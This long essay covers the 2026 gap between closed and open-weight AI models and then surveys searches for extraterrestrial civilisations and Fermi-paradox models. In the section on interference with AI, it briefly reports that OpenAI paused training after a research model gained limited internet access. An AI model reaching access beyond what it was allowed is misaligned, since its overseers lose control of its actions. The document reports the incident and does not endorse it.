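AI companies compete over months, so their race could be decided long before any of these political trends has moved noticeably. One way to measure how far apart competitors are is to compare closed models, which a company runs on its own computers, with *open-weight* models, which anyone can download. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took the best open-weight models on 3 December and looked up when a publicly available closed model had first reached the same score. The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. Amazon's Ergo, the best American one, was 177 days behind. Several leading open-weight models since 2024 had also been two to six months behind at launch. Anyone with enough computers can run open-weight models, and so need not be further behind than those models are.

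How far open-weight models lag behind closed ones depends on what the test measures. *Open-weight models*, from the research group Epoch AI, gives an average lag of about three months in October 2025. By May 2026, Epoch AI put the average since January at four months. The lag is longer in cybersecurity. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the scores of closed models from six to seven months earlier. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that Britain's AI Security Institute had found a lag of four to seven months with an older version of GLM. The institute's figure for most of 2025 was six to ten months.

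Public tests may understate how far the followers lag, perhaps because developers can train on questions that are already online. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on the public ones but eight to ten months on those with secret questions. The gap could also widen. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports an estimated gap of up to nine months for Chinese models. The United States has tightened the rules on renting advanced chips to Chinese companies, and American developers are making *distillation* (training a model on a rival's answers) harder. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scores 65 and Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 47.

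The closed leaders are much closer to each other. Fable 5.2 tops that index at its maximum setting, but at a more reasonable setting it ties with its rivals at 62, as thezvi points out in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. On 23 November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both published proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a 1979 conjecture that, roughly, some mathematical expressions are simple to define but impossible to compute efficiently. The two companies had worked independently, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP*. Google has been producing AI proofs too, as thezvi noted in *AI #196*.

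By the day the two proofs were published, at least two companies could solve a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for 47 years. The shared date doesn't show that they became able to do so at the same time, since either company could have held its proof back until it heard that the other was about to publish. Together with the test scores, the two proofs suggest that there are several close competitors, with a few American companies almost level and Chinese ones some months behind.

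### What the public gaps leave out

All these scores come from released models. In November 2026, Axios reported that unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI were far more capable than the companies' public ones, according to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* reports that an unreleased OpenAI model helped produce proofs for hundreds of other problems.

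Suppose a leader finishes a model in January and releases it in May, and a follower finishes an equally good one in August and releases it at once. The public gap is three months, but the real one is seven. Raschka makes the same reservation about his own figures. (Followers may hold models back too, which would offset some of the error.)

AI companies may be waiting longer to release their models. OpenAI has adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases, Anthropic says it may hold models back even at a commercial cost, and insiders are debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. The companies are making these decisions themselves, as no outside actor has halted the work. If the leading company stopped releasing its best models, the gap between publicly available models would shrink, even though the company's actual lead might be growing. Its rivals would also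 have fewer of its models' answers to train on, which would make copying less effective. Davidson considered copying the strongest objection to the idea that a leader could outgrow everyone else.

OpenAI has published one set of measurements that includes an unreleased model. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by its chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026), gives the log-perplexity of the company's models, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text, so lower is better. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi, 2026) reports little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then a huge leap to GPT-6.2 and a further gap to the next internal model. The scores leave out everything companies do to a model after its initial training on text, and companies prepare that text differently, which makes it difficult to compare companies. The scores therefore give some idea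 of the gap between OpenAI's public and private models, but not of the gap between OpenAI and Anthropic or Google.

Small differences on this scale have sometimes mattered a lot. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits, Warns Of Major Breakthroughs* reports that after upgrading to a model at about 0.76, OpenAI began to get answers to long-standing mathematical questions one after another. Pachocki expects more new abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, but doesn't know what they will be. If abilities arrive at thresholds like this, a company slightly ahead might have one that its nearest rival lacks altogether, at least for a few months. This is a mild version of the landscape with cliffs that Yudkowsky described in 2008, though no ability so far has made it possible for its owner to take over.

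A small gap today is also weak evidence of what will happen once AI does most of the work of improving AI. A lead of 93 days makes the leader about 1.2 times as capable as the follower if capability doubles every year, and about eight times as capable if it doubles every month. Pachocki says AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of OpenAI's latest models. He attributes most of the steep improvement in 2026 to long-term research and spending on computers, but thinks a rapid series of fundamental advances in pretraining could come as soon as 2027.

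A follower could still be dangerous at that point. Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, although it lags in cybersecurity, turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. Whether such abilities would deter a leader depends on how quickly the leader's defences improve.

Pachocki wants the companies to agree on limits, based partly on perplexity, that none of them would cross until they can monitor AI better. Such an agreement could keep the leaders roughly level as long as they all observed it, but each would have to let the others check how good its unreleased models are.

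## What has been looked for and not found

Earth's history is a poor guide to other worlds, but astronomers can check whether powers elsewhere have left a visible mark. People who call the universe silent may mean any of four things: nobody has picked up a radio or laser signal, no star or galaxy shows signs of large-scale engineering, nobody has found an alien object in the Solar System, or nothing from outside has visibly interfered with Earth. Any of these can be true without the others. For example, a power that sent no signals would still give off heat if it used the starlight of a whole galaxy, while a small dormant probe in the asteroid belt would give off almost nothing.

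### No radio or laser signals

Most radio searches look for signals in a very narrow range of frequencies, because no known natural source produces signals that narrow. The largest programme, Breakthrough Listen, began in 2015 with $100 million pledged over ten years. One of its surveys covered 1,327 stars within about 160 light-years. *A Wideband Technosignature Search of 210,191 Nearby Main-sequence Stars* (Croft, 2026) puts its limit at about 10¹³ watts, roughly the strength of the old Arecibo radar's beam.

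That figure is the power a transmitter would need if it transmitted equally in all directions. A transmitter that focuses its signal into a beam needs far less power, but only receivers inside the beam can detect it. Signals weaken with the square of the distance, so a transmitter ten times as far away must be 100 times as powerful for the same telescope to detect it.

Croft looked for signals spread over a wide band of frequencies. Modern transmitters on Earth increasingly use such signals, and searches for narrow signals miss them. The VLA Sky Survey, a set of radio images that a telescope array in New Mexico has been taking since 2017, covers 2 to 4 gigahertz. Croft used it to check 210,191 stars within 326 light-years and found 51 that seemed to coincide with a radio source. Fifty of those stars were of kinds known to emit radio waves naturally, and the remaining source turned out not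 to be at the star.

This search would have detected a steady transmitter of 4 × 10⁸ watts per hertz at a typical star. Croft quotes an estimate that all of Earth's transmitters together leak about 400 watts per hertz, a million times too little to detect. A civilisation that used as much energy as its planet receives from its star would still fall short by a factor of about a thousand.

Other teams have looked much further away. *The FAST-SETI Milky Way Globular Cluster Survey I* (2025) reports a search of five dense star clusters with China's FAST telescope, and *An Extragalactic Widefield Search for Technosignatures with the Murchison Widefield Array* (2024) covers 1,317 galaxies. Neither search found anything, but at such distances they could have detected only extremely powerful transmitters.

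| Search | Targets | Distance in light-years | Weakest transmitter it would have caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakthrough Listen | 1,327 stars | Up to about 160 | About 10¹³ watts |
| VLA Sky Survey | 210,191 stars | Up to 326 | About 8 × 10¹⁷ watts, spread evenly over the band |
| FAST | 5 star clusters | 13,000 to 21,000 | 0.7 to 1.8 × 10¹⁶ watts |
| Murchison Widefield Array | 1,317 galaxies | Millions or more | About 10²² watts |

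Astronomers have also listened to most stars only briefly, if at all. Since 2022 Breakthrough Listen has taken data from South Africa's MeerKAT telescope while other astronomers use it. *The First Decade of Breakthrough Listen* (MacMahon and Czech, 2026) reports that each observation lasts 290 seconds and that the survey adds about 29,000 new stars a month. At that rate it would need some 90 years to finish its list of 32 million stars, and the galaxy has about 100 billion. The survey would almost certainly miss a beacon that swept past Earth for a few minutes each year. Few searches have covered frequencies below 100 megahertz; *All-Sky Ultra-Narrowband Spectral Imaging with the OVRO-LWA* (2026) describes one of them.

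Breakthrough Listen's best-known candidate was a narrow, drifting radio signal that the Parkes telescope in Australia recorded from the direction of Proxima Centauri, the nearest star to the Sun. It passed every test the team then had, but the team later found similar signals in data from other parts of the sky, which meant that the source was human. The programme has also looked for lasers since December 2015, starting with 200 nearby stars, and has found none.

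*Broadband Searches for Extraterrestrial Technological Intelligence* (2026) argues that a nearby civilisation trying to get our attention would have been hard to miss. Old stars like the Sun don't appear in any radio survey, so one that did would stand out. The silence is therefore evidence against there being a civilisation within a few hundred light-years that wants Earth to hear it. It is much weaker evidence against a superintelligence that isn't trying to contact humans, or one that communicates between its outposts in tight beams.

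The radio evidence is stronger for whole galaxies. *Artificial Broadcasts as Galactic Populations* (2025) estimates that at most one moderately large galaxy in a million has radio beacons as powerful as all its stars combined, though the figure varies with the model.

### No engineered stars or galaxies

Heat is harder to hide than a signal, because any machine that uses energy must eventually release that energy as heat. In 1960 the physicist Freeman Dyson proposed looking for this heat around other stars. A civilisation might surround a star with solar collectors, which astronomers call a *Dyson sphere* even if they are a swarm of separate satellites. The collectors would absorb visible light and re-emit the energy as infrared. If they were at about room temperature, they would glow brightest near a wavelength of 10 micrometres. NASA's WISE satellite has mapped the whole sky at 12 and 22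 micrometres, so astronomers can search for such heat in existing images.

The G-HAT survey (Glimpsing Heat from Alien Technology) searched whole galaxies for waste heat from civilizations. Griffith, Wright and colleagues (2015), in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. III*, examined about 100,000 galaxies and found none that could be turning more than 85 per cent of its starlight into waste heat. Fifty could be turning more than half, but these are probably dusty galaxies in which many new stars are forming.

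A superintelligence might find a better energy source than starlight. Griffith and colleagues also ruled out any other energy supply more than 5.7 times the output of the galaxy's own stars. An earlier paper from the survey, *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. II* (2014), suggests that physics may offer no easily tapped source of free energy, since a civilisation that had one could make its galaxy glow far more brightly than any we see.

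Two searches from 2026 have tightened these limits. Huang, Tao and Zhang (2026), in *WISE/CatWISE Constraints on Dysonian Waste-Heat Technosignatures in Nearby Galaxies*, used 19,617 galaxies. If a fraction *f* of all galaxies were engineered, the chance of finding none among *N* would be (1 − *f*)^*N*, which falls to about 5 per cent when *f* = 3/*N*. A search that finds nothing therefore rules out any larger fraction with 95 per cent confidence. On this basis, at most about one nearby galaxy in 6,200 could be turning more than 21 per cent of a Milky Way's starlight into heat at room temperature. However, the team first removed every galaxy whose infrared colours suggested intense star formation or an active black hole, and this might have removed a real civilisation too.

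Curtis, Rowland and colleagues (2026), in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. V*, studied only 129 galaxies but modelled the stars, dust and black hole of each one. They tested the method 1,419 times by adding artificial waste heat to the data, in 11 amounts including zero. In galaxies that have stopped forming stars, they could detect a swarm that absorbed 4 to 5 per cent of the light. They found no swarms, and in the quietest galaxies the typical upper limit was below 0.3 per cent of the light. In a galaxy of 100 billion average stars, 0.3 per cent would still be the output of 300 million stars.

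A galactic power could escape these searches by radiating at temperatures too low for WISE to detect. Curtis and colleagues cite an earlier search by the astronomer Brian Lacki that ruled out completely enclosed, very cold galaxies among roughly three million, but a partly enclosed cold galaxy could still have gone unnoticed. So could a civilisation that used only small, dim stars, which last longest but contribute little of a galaxy's light.

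The light is also old. Half of the galaxies that Huang and colleagues used are more than roughly 270 million light-years away, so we see them as they were before the first dinosaurs. An expanding civilisation could have taken over any of them since then, because it needs only a few million years to cross a galaxy. (How far away the nearest such civilisation should be is a question for models of cosmic history.)

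Infrared searches also can't show how many powers are responsible for any heat they find. A galaxy with one ruler and a galaxy with a thousand rival states would look the same if they used the same amount of energy. The lack of heat therefore counts against expanding civilisations of either kind. All of these searches would miss a singleton that ruled the Milky Way but drew on only a few thousand stars.

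### What became of the Dyson sphere candidates

Project Hephaistos, led from Uppsala University in Sweden, looks for Dyson spheres around individual stars. In 2024 it announced seven candidates from a sample of about five million stars within roughly 1,000 light-years. All seven were red dwarfs with too much infrared light for their type. The project's models matched them to swarms covering about 7 to 17 per cent of the star, which roughly indicates how small a structure the search could detect. Even if all seven had been real, that would have been only about one star in 700,000.

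The project later added three weaker candidates. Korn, Suazo and colleagues (2026), in *Project Hephaistos*, found nothing odd about the stars, and those with spectra showed no signs of youth, which would explain a dusty disc. But the 12- and 22-micrometre images from WISE are blurry, so a distant, dusty galaxy almost directly behind a red dwarf would blend with it into a single source that is bright in the infrared and normal in visible light.

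Astronomers suspected such galaxies almost immediately. *Background Contamination of the Project Hephaistos Dyson Spheres Candidates* (2024) reported radio sources close to candidates A, B and G, and red dwarfs rarely emit radio waves steadily enough for surveys to detect. Sharper radio images showed that the source near G was the active core of a background galaxy. Ren, Garrett and colleagues then examined older images of the other nine candidates in *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates* (2026). They found clear evidence of contamination in B and C, suggestive evidence in A, marginal evidence in E, F, H and J, and none in D or I.

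The James Webb Space Telescope has since taken much sharper images of candidates D and E. Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026), in *Project Hephaistos*, report that each star has a galaxy about one arcsecond from it on the sky, and that the extra infrared comes from the galaxy. An arcsecond is the width of a small coin seen from a few kilometres away. Candidate D had looked clean in the older images, so the lack of visible contamination in candidate I does little to rule out a galaxy there too. The infrared signal from candidate I was also faint.

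The original team had calculated that about 12 stars in a million would appear close enough to a suitable background galaxy to cause confusion. They applied this rate only to the 200,000 stars that WISE had detected at the longer wavelengths, which gives two or three cases. But WISE may have detected some of those stars only because a galaxy was adding its light. Applying the rate to all five million stars gives about 60 cases. Zackrisson and colleagues think 60 is too high, because other tests would have removed some cases, but they consider it entirely possible that background galaxies explain all seven original candidates.

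New candidates will keep appearing. *An unresolved extreme warm infrared excess toward a nearby low-mass star* (2026) describes another small star with unexplained infrared light, and again WISE can't separate the star from a possible source behind it.

### No artefacts, and Hart's Fact A

Hart's 1975 paper starts from the observation, which he called Fact A, that there are no intelligent beings from outer space on Earth now. He considered four kinds of explanation. Interstellar travel might be impossible, others might have chosen not to come, they might not have had time, or they might have come without our noticing. He rejected all four and concluded that humanity is alone in the galaxy.

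The point about time is the strongest, since even slow ships could cross the galaxy in a small fraction of its age. Haqq-Misra and Fauchez (2022), in *Galactic settlement of low-mass stars as a resolution to the Fermi paradox*, quote Hart's estimate that settlers travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would cross it in 650,000 years without pauses, or about twice that if each pause lasted as long as a voyage. Settlers who set out more than two million years ago should have arrived by now.

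Haqq-Misra and Fauchez accept this timetable but not Hart's conclusion. They suggest that a civilisation that wanted to last would prefer stars smaller than the Sun, which shine for much longer. Stars drift past one another, so settlers could wait for a suitable one to come close. They calculate that a civilisation could settle every orange dwarf in the galaxy (13 per cent of all stars) within two billion years, with no journey much longer than two light-years. The Solar System would stay unsettled because the Sun is too large. This explanation works only if every group of settlers keeps to the same preference. Haqq-Misra and Fauchez acknowledge that a planet with life on it might attract visitors who wanted to study it.

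Fact A is also limited to living visitors on Earth today, so it does not rule out a probe in the asteroid belt or a visit 100 million years ago. Haqq-Misra and Fauchez say nobody can yet dismiss undiscovered traces of this kind. Telescopes show most asteroids only as points of light, and the catalogues lack most main-belt asteroids much smaller than a kilometre. A probe the size of a house could be there undetected, and astronomers might already have catalogued a larger one as an asteroid.

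The few existing searches cover very little of this territory. Radio astronomers have listened to two objects from outside the Solar System, 'Oumuamua in 2017 and 3I/ATLAS in 2025, and detected no artificial signal from either. This rules out a probe that was transmitting at the time on the frequencies they checked, but not a silent one.

A search might find alien debris as well as deliberate probes. Centauri Dreams' *Can the 'Zoo Hypothesis' Be Saved?* (2024) quotes an argument that spacefaring civilisations would produce a lot of debris, some of which would drift into the Solar System. The more civilisations the galaxy has had, the more debris should be here. A thorough search could therefore provide evidence even about civilisations that never meant to visit, but nobody has done one.

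### No open interference with AI

Nobody has systematically looked for interference either. No institution collects reports of failures at AI companies that might have an outside cause, so the evidence is limited to what engineers, journalists and governments would have noticed anyway.

People would certainly have noticed *open* interference, meaning action they could recognise as coming from outside Earth. An alien power might destroy data centres or the factories that make advanced chips. It might send a message telling people to stop, with proof of origin that nobody on Earth could fake. It might also make large training runs fail repeatedly in several countries, with nothing wrong in the hardware or the code. These failures would be the hardest sign to recognise, because large training runs often break down for ordinary reasons. Engineers would suspect interference only if the failures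 followed a pattern, such as always occurring when models reached the same level of ability.

No alien interference with AI development is on record, even though AI ability rose quickly throughout 2026. People were responsible for the pauses in AI work. OpenAI, for example, paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026. *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company's own account, attributes the pause to a research model that had gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI resumed training after cutting off live internet access.

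This record counts against any power that was already present, able to act and determined to prevent AI as capable as today's, but not against one that might ignore theorem-proving systems and act only against a superintelligence or the first self-replicating probe. The evidence will therefore grow stronger if AI keeps improving without interference.

The current wave of AI research began around 2012, so news of it can't have travelled more than about 14 light-years. A reply sent at the speed of light could have reached Earth by now only from within about seven light-years, a distance that includes only a handful of stars. A power further away could have interfered only if it already had something in or near the Solar System, or had acted before it knew what humans were doing. The absence of interference is therefore mainly evidence about monitors in or near the Solar System, and few searches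 for artefacts have looked for them.

*Covert* interference consists of actions that people would attribute to ordinary causes. For example, a power that wanted to keep researchers away from a certain design could alter a few numbers during an experiment so that the design scored badly. The team would then drop it like any other failed idea. If someone found the altered numbers, the changes would look like errors from a faulty chip. A power able to cross interstellar space could presumably do this.

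The record would then look the same as if nobody had interfered, because the power would choose only actions that could be explained without it. Since the hypothesis predicts nothing unusual, the absence of anything unusual neither supports it nor counts against it. Bostrom wrote in *Where Are They* that he could not see how to rule out conclusively that hidden civilisations are observing us, and the same is true of interference at this level.

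The speed of recent progress limits what a covert power could have been doing. If it was trying to stop AI, it has failed so far. If it was trying to slow AI down, it must have held back American and Chinese developers by similar amounts, since they remain only months apart. We have no comparison case to show how fast progress would have been without interference. Steering is harder to rule out, because a power that cared only about which designs succeed, or what values AI systems acquire, would not need to slow anyone down.

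| What nobody has found | Powers it counts against | Powers it leaves possible |
|---|---|---|
| Radio or laser signals | Those within a few hundred light-years that aim strong, steady signals at Earth; galaxies with beacons as powerful as all their stars | Those that don't broadcast, use tight beams or brief signals, or are too far away |
| Engineered stars or galaxies | Expanding civilisations that were already using a large share of a nearby galaxy's starlight when the light left it | Quiet civilisations; a galactic ruler that uses little energy; very cold or partial structures; expansion too recent for us to see |
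| Artefacts in the Solar System | Settlers living openly on Earth; very large structures nearby | Small or dormant probes; ancient visitors; settlers who avoid stars like the Sun |
| Interference with AI | A power with a local presence that openly stops AI at or below the level of December 2026 | One that has no objection, is waiting for a higher threshold, hasn't heard yet, or steers covertly |

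## How near other civilisations should be, by models of cosmic history

Whether the silence is surprising depends on how many civilisations there should have been. We know of only one inhabited planet, so researchers estimate that number with models that combine the ages of stars with the history of life on Earth. In the most detailed of these models, the nearest expanding civilisation is hundreds of millions of light-years away.

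### The Great Filter as a product of chances

*Fermi's paradox, extraterrestrial life and the future of humanity* (Verendel and Häggström, 2015) describes the Great Filter with three numbers. *N* is the number of planets in the observable universe that could support life, perhaps 10²². *p* is the chance that such a planet produces a civilisation at our present level, and *q* is the chance that this civilisation then becomes visible to astronomers everywhere. The expected number of visible civilisations is *Npq*. We see none, so *Npq* is probably no larger than about 1, which means that *pq* is no larger than about 10⁻²².

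The silence limits only the product of *p*, the chance that a civilisation like ours arises, and *q*, the chance that such a civilisation becomes visible. If *p* is 10⁻²², the sky would be empty even if every civilisation like ours became visible, because hardly any arise. In that case we can learn nothing from the silence about what superintelligence turns into, because there was nobody to build it. If *p* is one in a hundred, only about one in 10²⁰ of these civilisations becomes visible. That would mean they almost always die, stall or stay quiet after reaching roughly our stage, and AI would be an obvious possible cause.

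Hanson and Bostrom have argued that finding even simple life elsewhere would be bad news, since it would suggest that *p* is not so small and that *q* therefore is. Verendel and Häggström checked this with a Bayesian calculation, which starts from a *prior* (a spread of probabilities over the possible values) and updates it on evidence. They split *p* into the chance of getting as far as an amoeba and the chance of getting from there to us, so with *q* they had three unknown chances. Their first prior treated all values between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The second treated all orders of magnitude down to 10⁻¹⁰⁰ as equally likely, which gives more weight to very small chances. With either prior, discovering primitive life on one planet lowered the expected value of *q*, as Hanson and Bostrom had said.

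With the third prior, the same discovery raised it. This prior made the three chances equal, as they might be if a universe tends to be either friendly or hostile to complexity at every level. Life on another planet would then be a sign that we live in a friendly universe. Verendel and Häggström thought this prior a bit too extreme, but they could get the same result from one that allowed every combination of values. Nobody knows how closely the real chances are linked, so we can't tell from the silence alone whether the filter is behind us or ahead.

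### Ranges instead of best guesses

Researchers usually estimate the number of civilisations in our galaxy with the Drake equation, which multiplies seven factors, from the rate at which stars form to the time a civilisation stays detectable. They normally enter a single best guess for each factor. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord, argues that using single guesses creates most of the puzzle of why we see no other civilisations.

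If the expected number of civilisations in the galaxy is equally likely to be 200 or 0.01, there is roughly a 50 per cent chance that the galaxy is empty, even though the average of the two estimates is about 100. This is because the galaxy is almost certainly empty if the expected number is 0.01.

The same thing happens when many uncertain factors are multiplied. In the paper's example, each of nine factors could lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2. With a best guess of 0.1 for each, one star in a billion has a civilisation. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then have 100 civilisations, and the chance of finding it empty is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. If a computer instead draws each factor at random from its range, the galaxy is empty 21 per cent of the time, because a few low draws are enough to make the product tiny.

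The largest uncertainty by far in the real calculation is how readily life begins. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord generously assumed a median of one origin of life per habitable planet, but they gave that rate a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude because nobody knows which chemical route life took. Their estimate of the number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy had a mean of 27 million and a median of 0.32, and they put the chance that we are alone in the galaxy at 52 per cent. They then updated these figures on several kinds of negative evidence.

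| Evidence | Chance we are alone in the galaxy | Chance we are alone in the observable universe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 38% |
| No civilisations around 1,000 stars searched | 53% | 39% |
| No civilisation within about 60 light-years | 57% | 42% |
| No engineered galaxies among 100,000 | 66% | 54% |
| Nobody has settled our part of the galaxy | 99.6% | 85% |

The width of 50 orders of magnitude is a judgement, and a biologist could reasonably choose a much smaller one, but the general result is fairly robust. When the three researchers set every other factor to the most optimistic value in the literature, they still got a 41 per cent chance of an empty galaxy. They got 30 per cent when they randomly recombined other people's published guesses instead of using their own.

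The last row of the table should be read with more caution, because it assumes that we would recognise settlement if it had happened. A hidden ruler who kept everyone in the galaxy quiet would make that assumption false. If there is a one-in-ten chance that we would see nothing however many other civilisations existed, the 99.6 per cent falls to about 90 per cent. If that chance is one in two, it falls to about two-thirds.

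The silence also lowers the median estimate of how often life begins by a factor of between 7 and 10³⁷, depending on the evidence used, but at most roughly halves the median estimate of how long a civilisation lasts. This is because an unexpected silence mainly lowers our estimate of whichever factor we were least sure about, which here is the origin of life. On this model, the silence is therefore weak evidence that civilisations destroy themselves. It would be stronger evidence if biologists narrowed the uncertainty about the early steps to less than about seven orders of magnitude.

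Spahn and Teufl (2026), in *Revisiting the Fermi Paradox*, use a different kind of model, based on the rates at which life arises, evolves, dies out or reaches a space age. They also find that the lack of contact needs little explanation, because it is the expected outcome if Earth's timeline is typical.

### Hard steps and the date of our arrival

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter proposed that life on Earth had to pass through several *hard steps*, each of which would normally take much longer than a planet stays habitable. Candidates include the origin of life, the first complex cells and sexual reproduction.

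If a hard step takes *a* years on average and a planet has only *T* years, the chance that the step happens in time is about *T*/*a*. For *n* steps in sequence, the chance of completing them all is proportional to *Tⁿ*. With six hard steps, a planet that stays habitable twice as long is 64 times as likely to produce a civilisation, and one that lasts ten times as long is a million times as likely. (Doctors use the same formula for cancer, in which a cell typically needs six or seven unlikely mutations, and the predicted rise with age fits the data.)

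The theory also predicts that on the rare planets where every step succeeds, the steps tend to be evenly spaced, however much they differ in difficulty. The gap between steps should be about *T*/(*n* + 1), as should the time left after the last step. Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) use this spacing to estimate *n* from Earth's history in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*. They take Earth's habitable period to be 5.4 billion years. About 1.1 billion of those remain, which suggests about four hard steps. Life appeared within roughly 0.4 billion years of the start, which suggests about twelve. They settle on 6 as a cautious middle value and treat anything from 3 to 12 as plausible.

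With a power that high, humans seem to have arrived very early. About 95 per cent of stars last longer than the Sun, and the smallest last about two thousand times as long. If planets around small stars are habitable, nearly all civilisations should appear around those stars, trillions of years from now. Hanson and colleagues calculate that if planets can stay habitable for more than a trillion years, we are among the first 1 per cent of civilisations for almost any choice of the other values. Even if no planet stays habitable for more than ten billion years, six hard steps would put us in roughly the first tenth of civilisations.

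The puzzle depends on the power law. S. Jay Olson's earlier models of expanding civilisations don't use it. *Estimates for the number of visible galaxy-spanning civilizations and the cosmological expansion* (2015) puts the average appearance of intelligent life at 14.9 to 17.1 billion years after the Big Bang if no civilisation expands, with a standard deviation of about five billion years. Humans, at 13.75 billion years, are then slightly early, but not surprisingly so.

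*A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) proposes that evolution had no hard steps, and that each stage happened fairly soon after Earth's surface became suitable for it. In this view, humans came late because the planet changed slowly, not by chance. If this is right, beings like us might be a probable outcome on planets like ours. The *Tⁿ* law would lose its basis, and civilisations could be far more common than the hard-steps model allows.

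### A model of expanding civilisations

Hanson and colleagues propose a deadline to explain why we appeared so early in the universe's history. If expanding civilisations will soon fill the universe and prevent new ones from arising, any civilisation that evolves independently must do so before then. No new civilisations would arise in the trillions of years that planets around small stars stay habitable, so our arrival would not be unusually early.

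Their model has only three adjustable numbers. Earth's history supplies the first, which is the power *n*. The second is the overall rate at which expanding civilisations appear, and they fix it by treating the present date as a random draw from the dates on which such civilisations begin. (Humans don't have to become one for this to work. The paper compares it to judging a strange planet's gravity by how high you think you could jump, which you can do without jumping.)

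Hanson and colleagues infer the third number, the speed of expansion, from the absence of visible alien civilisations. In their model, expanding civilisations already hold 40 to 50 per cent of the universe. If they expanded slowly, we should see huge altered regions, many of them wider in the sky than the full Moon. Suppose a civilisation begins a billion light-years away and expands at half the speed of light. Ignoring the expansion of space, its light reaches us after a billion years and its ships after two billion, so anyone who evolves here in between can see it coming. At 90 per cent of light speed, the ships arrive only about 110 million years after the light. Few observers live during that gap, and the civilisation has already taken most of the places from which it would be visible. Because we see no altered regions, Hanson and colleagues conclude that civilisations expand at more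 than half the speed of light.

The fitted model has about one expanding civilisation per million galaxies. This count includes very small galaxies, and the Milky Way has about a thousand times as many stars as the average one, so the rate for galaxies like ours is nearer one in a thousand. The paper's figure for the density of galaxies puts neighbouring origins very roughly 800 million light-years apart. If two neighbours started at the same time and each spread at half the speed of light, they would meet about 800 million years later. That is consistent with the paper's estimate that our descendants, if they expanded too, would meet another civilisation about 200 million to 2 billion years from now.

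Quiet civilisations could be much closer, but only if hardly any of them become expanding ones. If the transition were common, there would be few quiet civilisations, because the model allows few expanding ones. If there are six hard steps and quiet civilisations last a million years, we should expect even one to be active in our galaxy today only if quiet civilisations outnumber expanding ones by more than ten million to one. We should expect one to have existed here at any time in the past only if the ratio exceeds ten thousand to one.

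A quiet superintelligence might last far longer than a million years. If it lasted for billions, the ratio needed to expect one here now would fall towards the lower figure of ten thousand to one. Even that ratio is hard to reconcile with optimism about our own future, because it gives a civilisation like ours less than one chance in ten thousand of ever expanding.

### What expansion would cost

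The model is useful only if civilisations can cross the space between galaxies. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) worked out what that would take in *Eternity in six hours*, using only technologies that known physics seems to allow. Their plan begins with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. Machines use the power to mine the planet and turn the material into solar collectors in orbit, which beam back energy for more mining. Each round of collectors speeds up the next, so the machines take Mercury apart in about 31 years, with most of the work done in the last four.

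The collectors then power launchers that fire probes directly at every galaxy within reach. Each probe carries a 30-gram machine that can copy itself from local material, plus a rocket to slow it down on arrival. Slowing down takes so much fuel that a fission-powered probe needs a launch mass of 35 tonnes to deliver those 30 grams.

| Rocket used to slow down | Launch speed, as a share of light speed | Galaxies within reach | Time the collectors need to power all the launches |
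|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 50% | 116 million | 30 minutes |
| Fusion | 80% | 762 million | 6 hours |
| Antimatter | 99% | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours |

If the self-copying machine weighed 500 tonnes instead of 30 grams, the collectors would need about 900 to 11,400 years to power the launches, which is still very little time by cosmic standards.

Armstrong and Sandberg name dust and rocket efficiency as the weakest parts of the design. At 99 per cent of light speed, a speck of dust can destroy a probe, so their design sends 40 to each galaxy to be reasonably sure that one arrives. The number needed grows exponentially with the amount of dust. If there were ten times as much, their formula would give about 700 trillion probes per galaxy at the greatest distances, and they concede that it would become difficult to reach anything beyond our local group of galaxies. Slower probes are much less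 vulnerable to dust.

They also ran the calculation backwards to find out who could have reached us. A civilisation that set out two billion years ago at half the speed of light could have come from any of about 2.6 million galaxies. For one that set out five billion years ago at 99 per cent of light speed, the figure is 388 million. None seems to have arrived. By the same 3/*N* rule as in the infrared searches, at most about one in 860,000 of those 2.6 million galaxies had sent out such an expansion by two billion years ago. (Because of the selection effect, this limit is softer than it looks.)

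The result makes the absence of visitors harder to explain by chance. If visitors could come only from our own galaxy, we might live in one that happened to produce nobody else. With millions of galaxies in range, either civilisations are extremely rare or something reliably stops them from spreading. Because expansion takes so few resources, a small group within a civilisation might carry it out alone. According to *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), which summarises Olson's work, a single ambitious civilisation among hundreds of galaxies is enough to start an aggressive expansion.

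### Does our early arrival support the model?

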